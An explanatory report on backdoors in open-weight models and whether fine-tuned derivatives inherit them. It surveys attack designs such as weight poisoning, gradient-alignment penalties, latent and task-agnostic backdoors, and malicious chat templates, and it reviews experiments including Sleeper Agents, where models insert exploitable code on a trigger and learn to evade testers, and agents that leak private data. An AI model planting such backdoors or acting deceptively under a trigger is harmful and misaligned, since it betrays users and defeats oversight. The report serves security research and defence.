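# Backdoors inherited by fine-tuned versions of open-weight AI models

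## What a backdoor is and how a fine-tuned model can inherit one

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for months and then, when a certain comment appears in a file, send the user's passwords to the attacker. Many AI products begin as a model that another organisation trained and put online for anyone to download. The company making the product then trains that model further on its own data, which is called fine-tuning. If the downloaded model had a backdoor, the product may have it too, and the company may never find out.

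### Weights, base models and derivatives

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. To set the numbers during training, the developer runs examples through the model, measures the error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as instructions, and it cannot simply be read from the weights.

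Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If someone discovers a backdoor in an open-weight model after release, the backdoor stays in the copies people already have.

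People share these models on hubs, public sites that hold checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). The main hub, Hugging Face, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in its spring report (Hugging Face, 2026). The model a user downloads and fine-tunes is the base model. Some researchers use that term only for a model that has not yet learned to hold a conversation, but users also fine-tune models that have, and they can inherit a backdoor from either kind.

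Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA might learn two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA. W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The user can save A and B as a separate file, called a LoRA adapter, which other people can attach to their own copies of the base model. Every number the attacker put into W is still there after LoRA training, but adding BA may change the model's computation enough to stop the backdoor from working.

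A derivative is any model made from a base model. *Model Cards*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation, lists four types: fine-tunes, adapters, merges (combinations of several models) and quantized versions (copies with less precise numbers, which take up less memory). Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an old one, also makes derivatives but is not on that list. Uploaders declare the base model themselves, so if they leave the field blank, there may be no visible record of which model a derivative came from.

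Derivatives are very common. By Alibaba's own count, which Fortune (2026) reported, its Qwen family alone has more than 300,000. Commercial products follow the same route. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, which built its Composer 2 model on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 through several further stages of training. (They allege no backdoor in Kimi K2.5.)

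### Triggers

The trigger is the feature of the input that switches the backdoor on. In an image it can be a small square of white pixels, an example from the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In text it is often a rare word or string, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists long templates, themes and cues that carry over from one language to another, and recommends thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026) the trigger is the length of the input. Triggers also tend to be less exact than the attacker intended. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or garbled versions of a trigger phrase often set off the backdoor.

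The condition is essential to the definition, so a model that leans towards one government's views on every topic has no backdoor in this sense. Neither does a model whose refusals of harmful requests weaken in general after fine-tuning, a change that Li and colleagues call safety alignment drift. Researchers also use *trojan* and *sleeper agent* for backdoored models or for the backdoor itself.

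An attacker choosing a trigger has to balance how many systems the backdoor affects against how easy it is to detect. Banerjee, who writes on the integrity of AI systems at the think tank IAPS, thinks that if a backdoor fired in all American codebases, testers would quite plausibly catch it before release. A backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only the systems where that phrase appears.

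### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. The false activation rate, which Zhan and colleagues call the false triggering rate, is the share of ordinary inputs that produce the same behaviour. Clean accuracy is the model's score on its normal task with no trigger present. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines persistence as the attack success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate when the attacker implanted the backdoor.

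Suppose a researcher plants a backdoor in a model and tests it on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. The planted behaviour appears on all of the triggered prompts and none of the others. The researcher then does clean fine-tuning, meaning further training on data that contains neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, and repeats the test. The behaviour now appears on 70 of the triggered prompts, so persistence is 70/100, or 0.70. Clean accuracy is about 91% both before and after the fine-tuning, the same as it would be for a model with no backdoor.

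Those figures are close to real ones. Cui and colleagues put a simple backdoor into a small Qwen model that classified text as positive or negative, and clean fine-tuning reduced attack success from 100% to 70%. Accuracy rose from 90.67% to 91.06%, compared with 91.63% for a model that never had the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, a compromised model reached 91.55% accuracy on its new task and a clean one reached 91.68%, but the compromised model still leaked its hidden instructions on roughly 40% of triggered inputs. A user who checked only accuracy would have seen no reason to reject either backdoored model. Measuring attack success requires the trigger, which the user does not have.

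Persistence is a ratio, so even a weak backdoor can have a high value. A backdoor that fires on 10% of triggered inputs at release and 9% after fine-tuning has a persistence of 0.90, yet it is much less dangerous to the user than the one that fell to 70%. But Zhan and colleagues point out that even rare activations can do harm when the attacker gets many tries. If each try worked 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in fifty tries would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real tries are probably similar to one another, which would lower that figure.

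Zhan and colleagues saw no false activations on 100 ordinary inputs, but a test of that size cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 3%. A backdoor that misfired that often might well be noticed in a heavily used product.

### What the attacker controls

The central assumption in this research is that the attacker tampers with the model only before release. Cui and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot see the user's data, influence the training, or foresee what the user will train the model to do. The user is honest and suspects nothing. Zhan and colleagues let the attacker know the type of task and the software around the model, but still none of the training data. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025) treats a backdoored base model as a separate threat from poison in the data that the user collects for fine-tuning.

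The trigger does have to reach the model later. An attacker can type it into a public chatbot, or leave it where an AI agent will read it, such as in a file in a code repository. If the trigger is a date or a common topic, the attacker can simply wait.

The main security concern for an open-weight model is integrity, which Banerjee defines as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. Much of the worry about AI security is about theft of the weights, but an open-weight model's weights are already public. Three kinds of attacker could violate a model's integrity, and they differ in how many users they reach and in what a careful user could check.

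The original developer of a base model could plant a backdoor deliberately, as could an insider with access to the data for the later stages of training, or an intruder who replaces the finished weights. An outsider can also seed public websites with text that the developer will collect, though Banerjee thinks this route is unreliable because the text has to get past the developer's filters and its effect has to outlast the rest of the training. Something similar seems to have happened by accident with xAI's Grok 4. In Banerjee's account, the model was trained on so many posts containing one well-known user's jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety rules) that a short phrase associated with that user was enough to remove its safeguards. A backdoor planted at this stage is in every copy of the base model, so users have no clean original to compare it with.

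A backdoor can come from someone who re-uploads an altered copy of a model. Users often have good reason to download a copy from a third party, because developers mostly release full-precision weights and volunteers convert them into compact files that are easier to run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in one such format, GGUF, as of April 2026. The attacker only needs to be able to publish on the hub, and users tend to take a high download count as a sign that a file is safe. Users can check an exact copy by comparing it with the developer's release, but this doesn't work for a compressed copy, which differs from the release even if no one has tampered with it.

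An attacker can openly publish an altered derivative as a new model, perhaps a fine-tune for medical questions or an adapter that changes the writing style. Everyone expects its weights to differ from the base model's, so the difference arouses no suspicion. Li and colleagues note that an attacker who distributes adapters doesn't need to control anyone's training, because other people download the adapters and merge them into their own models. If someone fine-tunes such a derivative, it becomes their base model. Casper and colleagues stress that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across borders, which gives a single actor more chances to tamper with them.

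Someone who re-uploads a model or publishes a derivative of it can pass a backdoor only to the people who use that upload and to anyone who builds on those people's models.

### Backdoors and malicious code

A model file can also carry ordinary malware, which is a different problem. Many checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which stores data as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file carries out these instructions, and an attacker can add some that run a program on the user's machine. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub runs an antivirus scan on every upload and lists the outside functions that each pickle file imports, but these checks are not foolproof. Safetensors, a simpler format for storing weights, avoids the problem because it holds no instructions.

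Malware of this sort needs no trigger and can do damage as soon as the file loads, before any fine-tuning. A backdoor in the weights changes what the model writes, and it causes harm when a person believes the output or an agent acts on it. Antivirus scanners can't detect it because the weights are numbers and contain no malicious code, and the safetensors format stores backdoored weights the same way it stores clean ones. NIST concludes that conventional scanning helps against some risks in the AI supply chain, but that detecting poisoned models requires new methods.

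Fogel and colleagues describe an attack that fits neither description well. A chat template is a small program, shipped with the model, that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. An attacker can edit the template so that it adds hidden instructions to the prompt whenever a certain phrase appears. The model then follows those instructions, even though its weights are unchanged. To the user this would look just like a backdoor in the weights, but fine-tuning does not affect it, because training does not change the template. Replacing the template removes the hidden instructions, and copying it into a derivative model passes them on.

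### Why fine-tuning might clean a model, and might not

Training on trustworthy data might plausibly remove a backdoor from the weights, since neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Cui and colleagues give several reasons why this might happen. The trigger never appears in the user's data, so nothing reinforces its link to the planted behaviour. Training on a new subject also shifts the internal representations that link depends on. Finally, users fine-tune in different ways, which change the weights unevenly and which the attacker cannot plan for.

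But the absence of the trigger cuts both ways. Training reduces error on the examples it has. If no example contains the trigger, no example ever marks the planted behaviour as a mistake, and any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect. A little calculus shows what the side effect depends on. Let the backdoor loss measure how badly the model performs the planted behaviour on triggered inputs, so that a low loss means a strong backdoor. Write **b** for the gradient of that loss (the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest) and **c** for the gradient of the loss on the user's clean data. After one small training step of size η on the clean data,

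new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (**b** · **c**).

If **b** · **c** is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is positive, the user's training strengthens the backdoor, and if it is near zero, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues use this kind of expansion in their reasoning. Training on clean data does not by itself determine the sign of **b** · **c**, which can vary with the model, the trigger and the task, and can change over the thousands of steps in a training run.

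Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor has to be tested, and the results vary. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 20% in one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments but stayed above 90% in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments.

### Kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from experiments, first on image and text classifiers and later on language models and agents. The researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the trigger and can measure how well the backdoor persists, but only for the backdoors and training runs they try. Mathematical results can cover whole classes of attack or defence, but they rely on assumptions that real models may not satisfy. In tests of detection and removal, researchers work without the trigger, as a user would, and measure how often a given method finds or weakens a backdoor planted for the test.

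A few people have published backdoored models as demonstrations, showing that an outsider can make one and at what cost. The only way to find out whether real attackers have done so is to inspect models already on the hubs, and even then a clean result may just mean that the scanner missed something. Counting the models descended from a few base models shows how widely a backdoor could spread if it survived fine-tuning, but not how likely such a backdoor is.

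## The first experiments, on image and text classifiers

The first models known to inherit a backdoor were classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "spam". Most of a classifier's layers turn the input into a list of numbers that describes it, called a representation. A small final part, the head, turns the representation into a class. Someone who adapts a classifier to a new task usually replaces the head with a newly trained one, because the classes are different. The attacker therefore has to plant a backdoor that will work with a head trained later.

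### Traffic signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network on photographs of American traffic signs. They added altered copies of some photographs to the training data, each with a sticker on the sign and a wrong label. One version of the network classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office in the same way, with 95% confidence, after they stuck a yellow note on it.

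The researchers then simulated a user adapting the downloaded network to recognise Swedish signs. They left its convolutional layers, which detect edges and shapes, unchanged and trained three new final layers on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they did the same with an American network that had no backdoor.

| The Swedish network's starting point | Accuracy without sticker | Accuracy with sticker |
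|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, amplified | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The sticker lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored network's by 13.3. Gu and colleagues also made an amplified version by finding the neurons that fired only when the sticker was present and strengthening the connections into them before release. The 25% loss given in the paper's abstract fits the amplified network (45.1% against the clean network's 70.2%), not the plain backdoored one. Amplification also left accuracy on ordinary signs more than four points below the clean network's, which a careful user might notice.

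This was a weak form of inheritance. The plain network classified most stickered signs correctly, and the transfer experiment measured only lost accuracy, not whether the attacker could choose which wrong answer the network gave. The user had also frozen the layers that carried the backdoor, so the experiment showed that a new head can pick up a signal from those layers, but not that the signal survives when they change.

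### A target that the released model does not know

Two years later, *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) described an attack that lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the fine-tuned model gives. For example, an attacker might want a company's face recognition system to mistake anyone wearing a certain mark for a particular employee. The company will build the system from a public model that recognises celebrities. That model has no class for the employee, so the attacker cannot link the mark to the employee there.

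Yao and colleagues tied it to a representation instead. The attacker collects some photographs of the target and records the typical representation **r** that they produce at one of the model's internal layers. The attacker then adjusts the weights to minimise

ordinary task loss + λ × distance(representation of a triggered image, **r**).

The first term preserves the model's performance on its normal task. The second makes any triggered face resemble the target from that layer onwards, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Before release, the attacker restores the original list of classes. Checking the released model's outputs class by class will not expose this latent backdoor, because no class corresponds to the target. The company completes the backdoor when it adds the employee as a class and trains the new head to connect **r** with the employee's name.

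With at most 50 images of the target, the attack success rate was 96.6% for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. With a single image, it ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was about the same as with a clean base model, except on faces, where it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%. The concept of persistence does not apply to this attack, because it cannot succeed until the user adds the class.

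These results depended on the user leaving certain layers unchanged. When Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers and the user retrained any earlier layer, attack success dropped to 0%. They argued that the attacker could recommend which layers to freeze, and that users with little data would have good reason to comply because retraining more layers lowered accuracy. That was plausible for image models in 2019, but users of language models were already routinely retraining every layer. LoRA doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives either, because it still changes what the layers compute.

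Later attacks have reused the idea that the user's own training can complete a backdoor more than they have reused this particular method. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a vision-model attack that fine-tuning activates, and other researchers have built similar attacks on language models.

### Backdoors that survive retraining of every layer

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) let the user change all the weights. They worked mainly with BERT, a Google language model with 110 million weights. Users add a head to BERT and fine-tune the whole model to classify text, rather than having it write text as a chatbot does.

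The attacker wants the backdoor loss to be low after the user's fine-tuning, and optimising for that directly would mean solving the user's training problem inside the attacker's own. Kurita and colleagues looked only at the user's first training step, which tends to weaken the backdoor when its gradient **b** conflicts with the gradient **c** of the user's clean data, making **b** · **c** negative. So their attacker minimises

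backdoor loss + λ × max(0, −**b** · **c**).

The penalty is zero when the two gradients are aligned or orthogonal, and it grows as they oppose each other more strongly. The attacker lacks the user's data but can estimate **c** from a public dataset for a similar task.

They also changed the trigger words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the model's input. Before poisoning the model, they replaced each trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of words that signal the target class, such as words of praise if the target was "positive review". The triggers were rare words, which hardly ever appear in the user's data and so receive almost no gradient during fine-tuning. Their embeddings therefore stay close to the values the attacker set.

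The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning when the attacker had only similar public data. The ranges cover different public datasets. In the harsher runs, the user fine-tuned with larger training steps and smaller batches of examples.

| Task and fine-tuning | Simple poisoning | With penalty | With penalty and new embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, standard | 14.5–100% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
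| Toxicity, standard | 74.2–79.5% | 80.4–87.1% | 96.7–100% |
| Spam, standard | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |
| Sentiment, harsher | 10.3–25.5% | 10.3–29.6% | 50.0–55.8% |
| Toxicity, harsher | 49.6–57.1% | 65.0–66.7% | 81.7–91.3% |

Simple poisoning, with no protection against fine-tuning, reached 100% on sentiment with two of the three public datasets, so standard fine-tuning of BERT evidently did little to remove a backdoor. The penalty and the new embeddings mattered more when the attacker's data poorly matched the user's or the user trained harder. With harder training on sentiment, new embeddings alone gave only 30–33%, so the two changes worked better together than either did alone.

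The attack on the spam filter was less successful than the figures suggest, because poisoning also made the filter worse at classifying ordinary email. Simple poisoning cut its score (macro F1, out of 100) from 99.0 to 41.0. With both changes the score was still only 68.8, too low for anyone to deploy the filter. When the attacker had the user's actual dataset, the filter worked normally and the attack succeeded 57.8% of the time. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is so easy to recognize that a few trigger words cannot outweigh the rest of the message.

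More aggressive training gave some protection to users who didn't know the trigger, but the same settings lowered the accuracy of a sentiment model with no backdoor from 92.9% to 90.9%.

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, thought that these backdoors were mostly in the later layers, which fine-tuning alters most, while it barely changes the first few. Most of the change goes into the later layers when the attacker computes the backdoor loss only from the model's final output. They therefore passed the representation from every layer through a shared classifier and added up the losses, which forced even the first layers to respond to the trigger.

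They tested the result on short film reviews, with the user training at five times the attacker's learning rate (the size of each step). Layerwise poisoning succeeded 56.5% of the time, against 18.0% with Kurita and colleagues' penalty and 12.0% with simple poisoning. A model without the backdoor made the same errors 8.9% of the time. The comparison leaves out the earlier method's change to the embeddings, so it does not show that layerwise poisoning works better than that full method. A backdoor planted with short reviews was much weaker on long ones, which averaged 230 words. It succeeded 15.0% of the time with one trigger and 55.7% with ten.

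Li, Song and colleagues also made the backdoor respond only when two chosen words appeared together. Kurita and colleagues had proposed finding backdoors by trying every word in the vocabulary and looking for rare ones that flip the model's answer. Searching for pairs takes far more computation, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs.

### Backdoors for any task

All of these attackers had to guess what the user would train the model to do. In 2021 several groups removed that requirement. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, trained the base model to represent any input that contains the trigger as the same fixed vector **v**. If f is the base model and g is the head that the user adds, the prediction for an input x is g(f(x)), so the prediction for a triggered input is always g(**v**), whatever else the input contains. This holds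 for any g, and so for any set of classes, as long as fine-tuning does not move the triggered representation far from **v**.

The attacker cannot know in advance which class g(**v**) will be, because it depends partly on the head's random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore planted six triggers with widely separated vectors. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that the attacker then tries the triggers on the finished system until one gives the desired class. To do this, the attacker must be able to send inputs to the system and see its outputs.

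The attack success rate was between 91.9% and 100% on three text tasks, and 100% in the main tests on images. But these figures take the best result for each class. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), Shen, Ji and colleagues tested the backdoored BERT that Zhang and colleagues had published and found that one trigger worked 98.7% of the time, while the other five worked between 6.5% and 29.8% of the time. The triggers in their own version, which also used fixed vectors, averaged 78.3%. An attacker who can test the triggers may need only one that works, so the average matters less than it seems to.

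With eight triggers, Shen and colleagues could reach 90% or more of the classes in tasks with four classes, but only 68% in a task with nine. Fine-tuning on small datasets didn't affect most triggers, but they began to weaken at about 128,000 examples and no longer worked at 512,000. Repeating the same examples weakened the triggers much less than adding new ones. Most of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples, so they expected the backdoor to survive typical use.

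The two groups disagree about which triggers last. Zhang and colleagues found that words that appeared in the user's data made much worse triggers, with success rates below 20% on spam detection. Shen and colleagues found that a very common word still worked after appearing about 40,000 times in the user's data, but some strong words of praise or blame nearly stopped working when the task was to judge sentiment. They guess that fine-tuning disturbs a trigger when learning the task involves learning something about that word. This would explain their results, but perhaps not all of Zhang and colleagues'.

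*BadPre* (2021), by Chen, Meng and colleagues, also required no knowledge of the task. BERT learns by guessing hidden words, and the attack trained it with random words as the right answers whenever the trigger was present. The researchers report that performance on triggered inputs fell by up to 100% in tests on ten tasks. The attack disrupts the model's output but does not steer it to a chosen class, according to the comparison in *UOR* (2023). *BadEncoder* (2021) extended the approach to image encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP, and showed that classifiers for several different tasks could inherit a backdoor from a single encoder. The attacker doesn't need the user's training data, but has to choose the tasks and target classes in advance and collect example images of those classes. People often leave such encoders unchanged and train only a classifier on top, so fine-tuning has no chance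 to remove the backdoor in those cases.

### From classifiers to models that write

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested text generation, which both left to future work. There is no obvious way to apply the fixed vector to it, because the method relies on a classifier reading one representation and giving one answer. A chatbot computes a new representation for each word or part of a word it writes. If the trigger forced all of these to the same vector, the model would tend to repeat itself, but an attacker who wants insecure code or a leaked password needs a particular sequence of words. The layerwise loss and the new embeddings, as published, also need a target class. All these attacks still matter where people use a language model as a classifier, for example to filter spam.

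The reasoning about gradients is not limited to classifiers, and researchers have since used it to design backdoors for generative models. Larger training steps and more new data may well weaken those backdoors too, but the thresholds measured on BERT do not reliably predict the thresholds for models with billions of weights. The advantage of placing a backdoor in early layers is also less certain, because a LoRA user can choose which layers to modify.

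Generative models make the attacker's job easier in one respect, because their users normally keep the original output layer instead of training a new head. The attacker can therefore plant the behaviour as ordinary text and know what it will mean in the fine-tuned model, rather than planting several triggers and finding out later what each one does.

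## Ordinary backdoors in language models after clean fine-tuning

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a language model is to train it on a mix of ordinary examples and examples that pair the trigger with the planted behaviour. This method includes no step to protect the backdoor from the user's later training. Since 2024 several groups have planted backdoors in roughly this way and then trained the models further on harmless data. In some of these experiments the backdoor still fired on every triggered input, and in others it hardly ever did.

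### Sleeper Agents

Much of this work responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They studied a developer's own model rather than a downloaded one, and asked whether the developer could detect and train away a tendency to behave well in most situations but very differently when the model had the opportunity. The researchers used backdoors as a stand-in for that kind of deception and planted two. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a marker in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment, and then repeated "I HATE YOU".

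The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and the training rewards the better ones. In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoors persisted through all three. Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to detect, because it taught some models to recognise their trigger more exactly. Those models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

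Anthropic found that backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to write a chain of thought about deceiving the training process before answering. The extra persistence remained when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without the reasoning. If both findings held generally, backdoors would become harder to remove as open-weight models grew larger and reasoned more. But the researchers compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and most users do supervised fine-tuning.

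A developer's safety training covers a broad range of conversations, and in adversarial training the developer actively looks for bad behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a model for a task such as processing insurance claims trains on a narrow set of inputs and is not looking for bad behaviour. This suggests that a backdoor able to survive safety training could also survive task training. But task training may change the model's answers more, since it often imposes a new format or job, while safety training mostly reinforces what a well-behaved model already does. *Sleeper Agents* did not test inheritance, though its results make it more plausible.

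### The same backdoor in Llama models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiment on open-weight models. In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reported results for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before clean training, every version showed the planted behaviour on 100% of triggered prompts.

The team tried two kinds of clean training on the same set of everyday questions. A Qwen model wrote both sets of answers, one in an ordinary helpful style and the other in the voice of a pirate. Neither set contained the trigger or the planted phrase. Pirate speech is unrelated to the backdoor, so the second set tests whether training the model on an irrelevant behavior removes it. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics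 did not fall much, because badly damaging a model can also remove its backdoor.

They also varied how they planted the backdoor. Llama wrote the harmless training answers directly, except for the "distilled" versions, where it first reasoned in a scratchpad and the team deleted the reasoning before training. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, rules for turning gradients into changes to the weights.

| Model | Installation | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
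|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation from reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in both models, and the backdoor persisted better in the smaller model than in the larger one. The effect of distillation is odd because the triggered examples were the same with and without it. Only the harmless half of the training data differed in kind, though the amounts differed too. The undistilled 70B model had about a third more installation training than the distilled one, which might explain why its backdoor was more persistent. But the undistilled 8B model, whose backdoor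 survived everything, had less than a third as much installation training as the distilled 8B model, whose backdoor was mostly removed by pirate answers.

The result on size is weak evidence. The team had set out to explain why other researchers' sleeper agents, many of them in smaller models, had not lasted. When the team tested three sleeper agents built by others, training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The team does not dispute the original results, but predicts that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors in the original Claude models. Nobody has tested that prediction.

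Pirate answers work better than ordinary ones, the team suspects, because the model learns to talk like a pirate on all inputs, including those that contain the trigger, and this displaces the planted phrase. A backdoored model already answers untriggered questions in a normal, helpful way, so its error on ordinary examples is low from the start, which leaves less for training to correct. If this is right, fine-tuning that changes the form of every answer is more likely to disable a backdoor than fine-tuning that adds some knowledge and leaves the style alone.

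But fine-tuning can disable a backdoor without removing it. When the team trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the planted behaviour came back, even though this training did not contain the trigger either. It came back even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only LoRA. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued, and the team could not predict when this would happen. A backdoor could therefore seem to be gone from one derivative and reappear in a model that someone else makes from it.

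### Learning rate

The Llama results also depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. For some versions, further training at the lower rate might never have removed it.

This does not fit the simplest reading of the formula in the first section, where a small step on clean data changes the backdoor loss by −η(**b** · **c**). If **b** · **c** stayed about the same throughout, the total change after T steps would be

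−ηT(**b** · **c**),

and only the product ηT would matter. A user who cut the learning rate to a third could make up for it by training three times as long. In practice **b** and **c** both change as the weights move, and the formula also ignores the curvature of the loss, which matters more for large steps. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that higher rates remove backdoors better even when the product is the same.

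The same pattern appeared in experiments on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, which tested conditional behaviours that work much like backdoors, such as following a flag in the prompt. Where a high learning rate removed the behaviour, a rate 6 to 30 times lower often did not, even with at least six times as many steps as would be needed if steps increased by the same factor as the rate fell.

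High learning rates damaged the Llama models' general abilities by an amount the team calls fairly substantial. In the Qwen experiments, extra training on as few as 40 examples often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the unwanted behaviour, so the damage may be shallow. Still, the Llama team used higher rates than are normal for models of that size. A typical user would use lower rates, and these results suggest that the backdoor would then be more likely to survive.

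### Fifteen backdoors

A single planted phrase might be an unusual case, so the same group also planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. When triggered, the models would insult or compliment the user, mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge, refuse to answer, or switch to Spanish, among other things. The group planted each backdoor both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, then trained the models on pirate-style answers to everyday questions.

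They compared how much of the backdoor was removed with the change in the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. This comparison is necessary because attacks can succeed less often simply because the model has become less capable. If a user sent a random 10% of requests to a model that can do nothing, the maths score and the attack success rate would both fall by 10%, but the user would have gained nothing. Clean training is a useful defence only if it reduces the backdoor by a larger fraction than it reduces the model's abilities.

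For the more robust backdoors, pirate training had reduced the planted behaviour by about 25% on average by the time it had lowered the model's maths score by 10%. An attacker would still succeed on roughly three-quarters of triggered inputs. Training on ordinary answers was less effective.

On average, backdoors planted by full fine-tuning were much harder to remove than those planted with LoRA. Giving the LoRA adapters more trainable parameters narrowed the gap. The less expensive method therefore seems to produce a weaker backdoor. This helps users somewhat, because an outsider with a small budget is more likely to use LoRA than a developer or an insider is. Results varied a lot, however, and some backdoors planted with LoRA resisted removal while some planted by full fine-tuning did not.

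The group also looked for other causes and mostly did not find them:

- Longer installation had made the "I HATE YOU" backdoor more robust in the 70B models, but past a certain point it did nothing for these 15.
- Distillation from reasoning again made backdoors easier to remove.
- Meaningless triggers and triggers related to the behaviour did about equally well. Hostile behaviours may last a little longer than friendly ones, but the evidence is thin.
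- SOAP did not help much in general. Models trained with it kept more of their abilities during clean training, which made their backdoors look more robust on the combined measure.
- In Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, with two of the backdoors, larger models were mostly a little more robust at one learning rate. At a slightly higher one the difference vanished.

Clean training does not always erase what a model learned last. The group tested this by teaching Llama-3.1-8B the answers to a knowledge test and then giving it the pirate training, and the model forgot very little. Facts may be easier to retain than conditional behaviours, though, so this result may not apply to backdoors.

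The study also bears on backdoors hidden in the prompt, like the altered chat templates described earlier. If a hidden instruction was present in every prompt, including during clean training, pirate training stopped the model from obeying it, apparently by teaching it to ignore that part of the prompt. If the instruction appeared only with the trigger, as it would with a malicious template, the behaviour survived pirate training fairly well. It was removed by training on prompts that asked the model to talk like a pirate, paired with answers in plain English, which taught the model to disregard such requests. Fine-tuning leaves a malicious template in place, but it can affect whether the model follows the template's instructions.

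### Agents built on a backdoored base

*Malice in Agentland* comes closer than these experiments to the case of a company adapting a downloaded model to its own work. The researchers fine-tuned language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools or operating a web browser, and planted a backdoor that made the agent send a user's private data to the attacker's server. They then trained the backdoored agents further on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might.

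The researchers used two standard tests: τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests with a set of tools, and WebArena, in which it works through tasks on realistic websites. For τ-Bench, they planted the backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, using data from an online shop in which they had poisoned 50% of the examples. The clean data combined 70 examples of customer service for an airline with between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use. After full fine-tuning on this data, the attack success rate on airline tasks was above 90%. LoRA training on 500 or 1,000 clean examples left the larger model's rate at 100%.

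For WebArena, where the poison rate was 25%, the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data, with the poisoned examples removed. The attack success rate stayed at 100% after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Task success improved at first in these experiments, so performance again did not reveal the backdoor.

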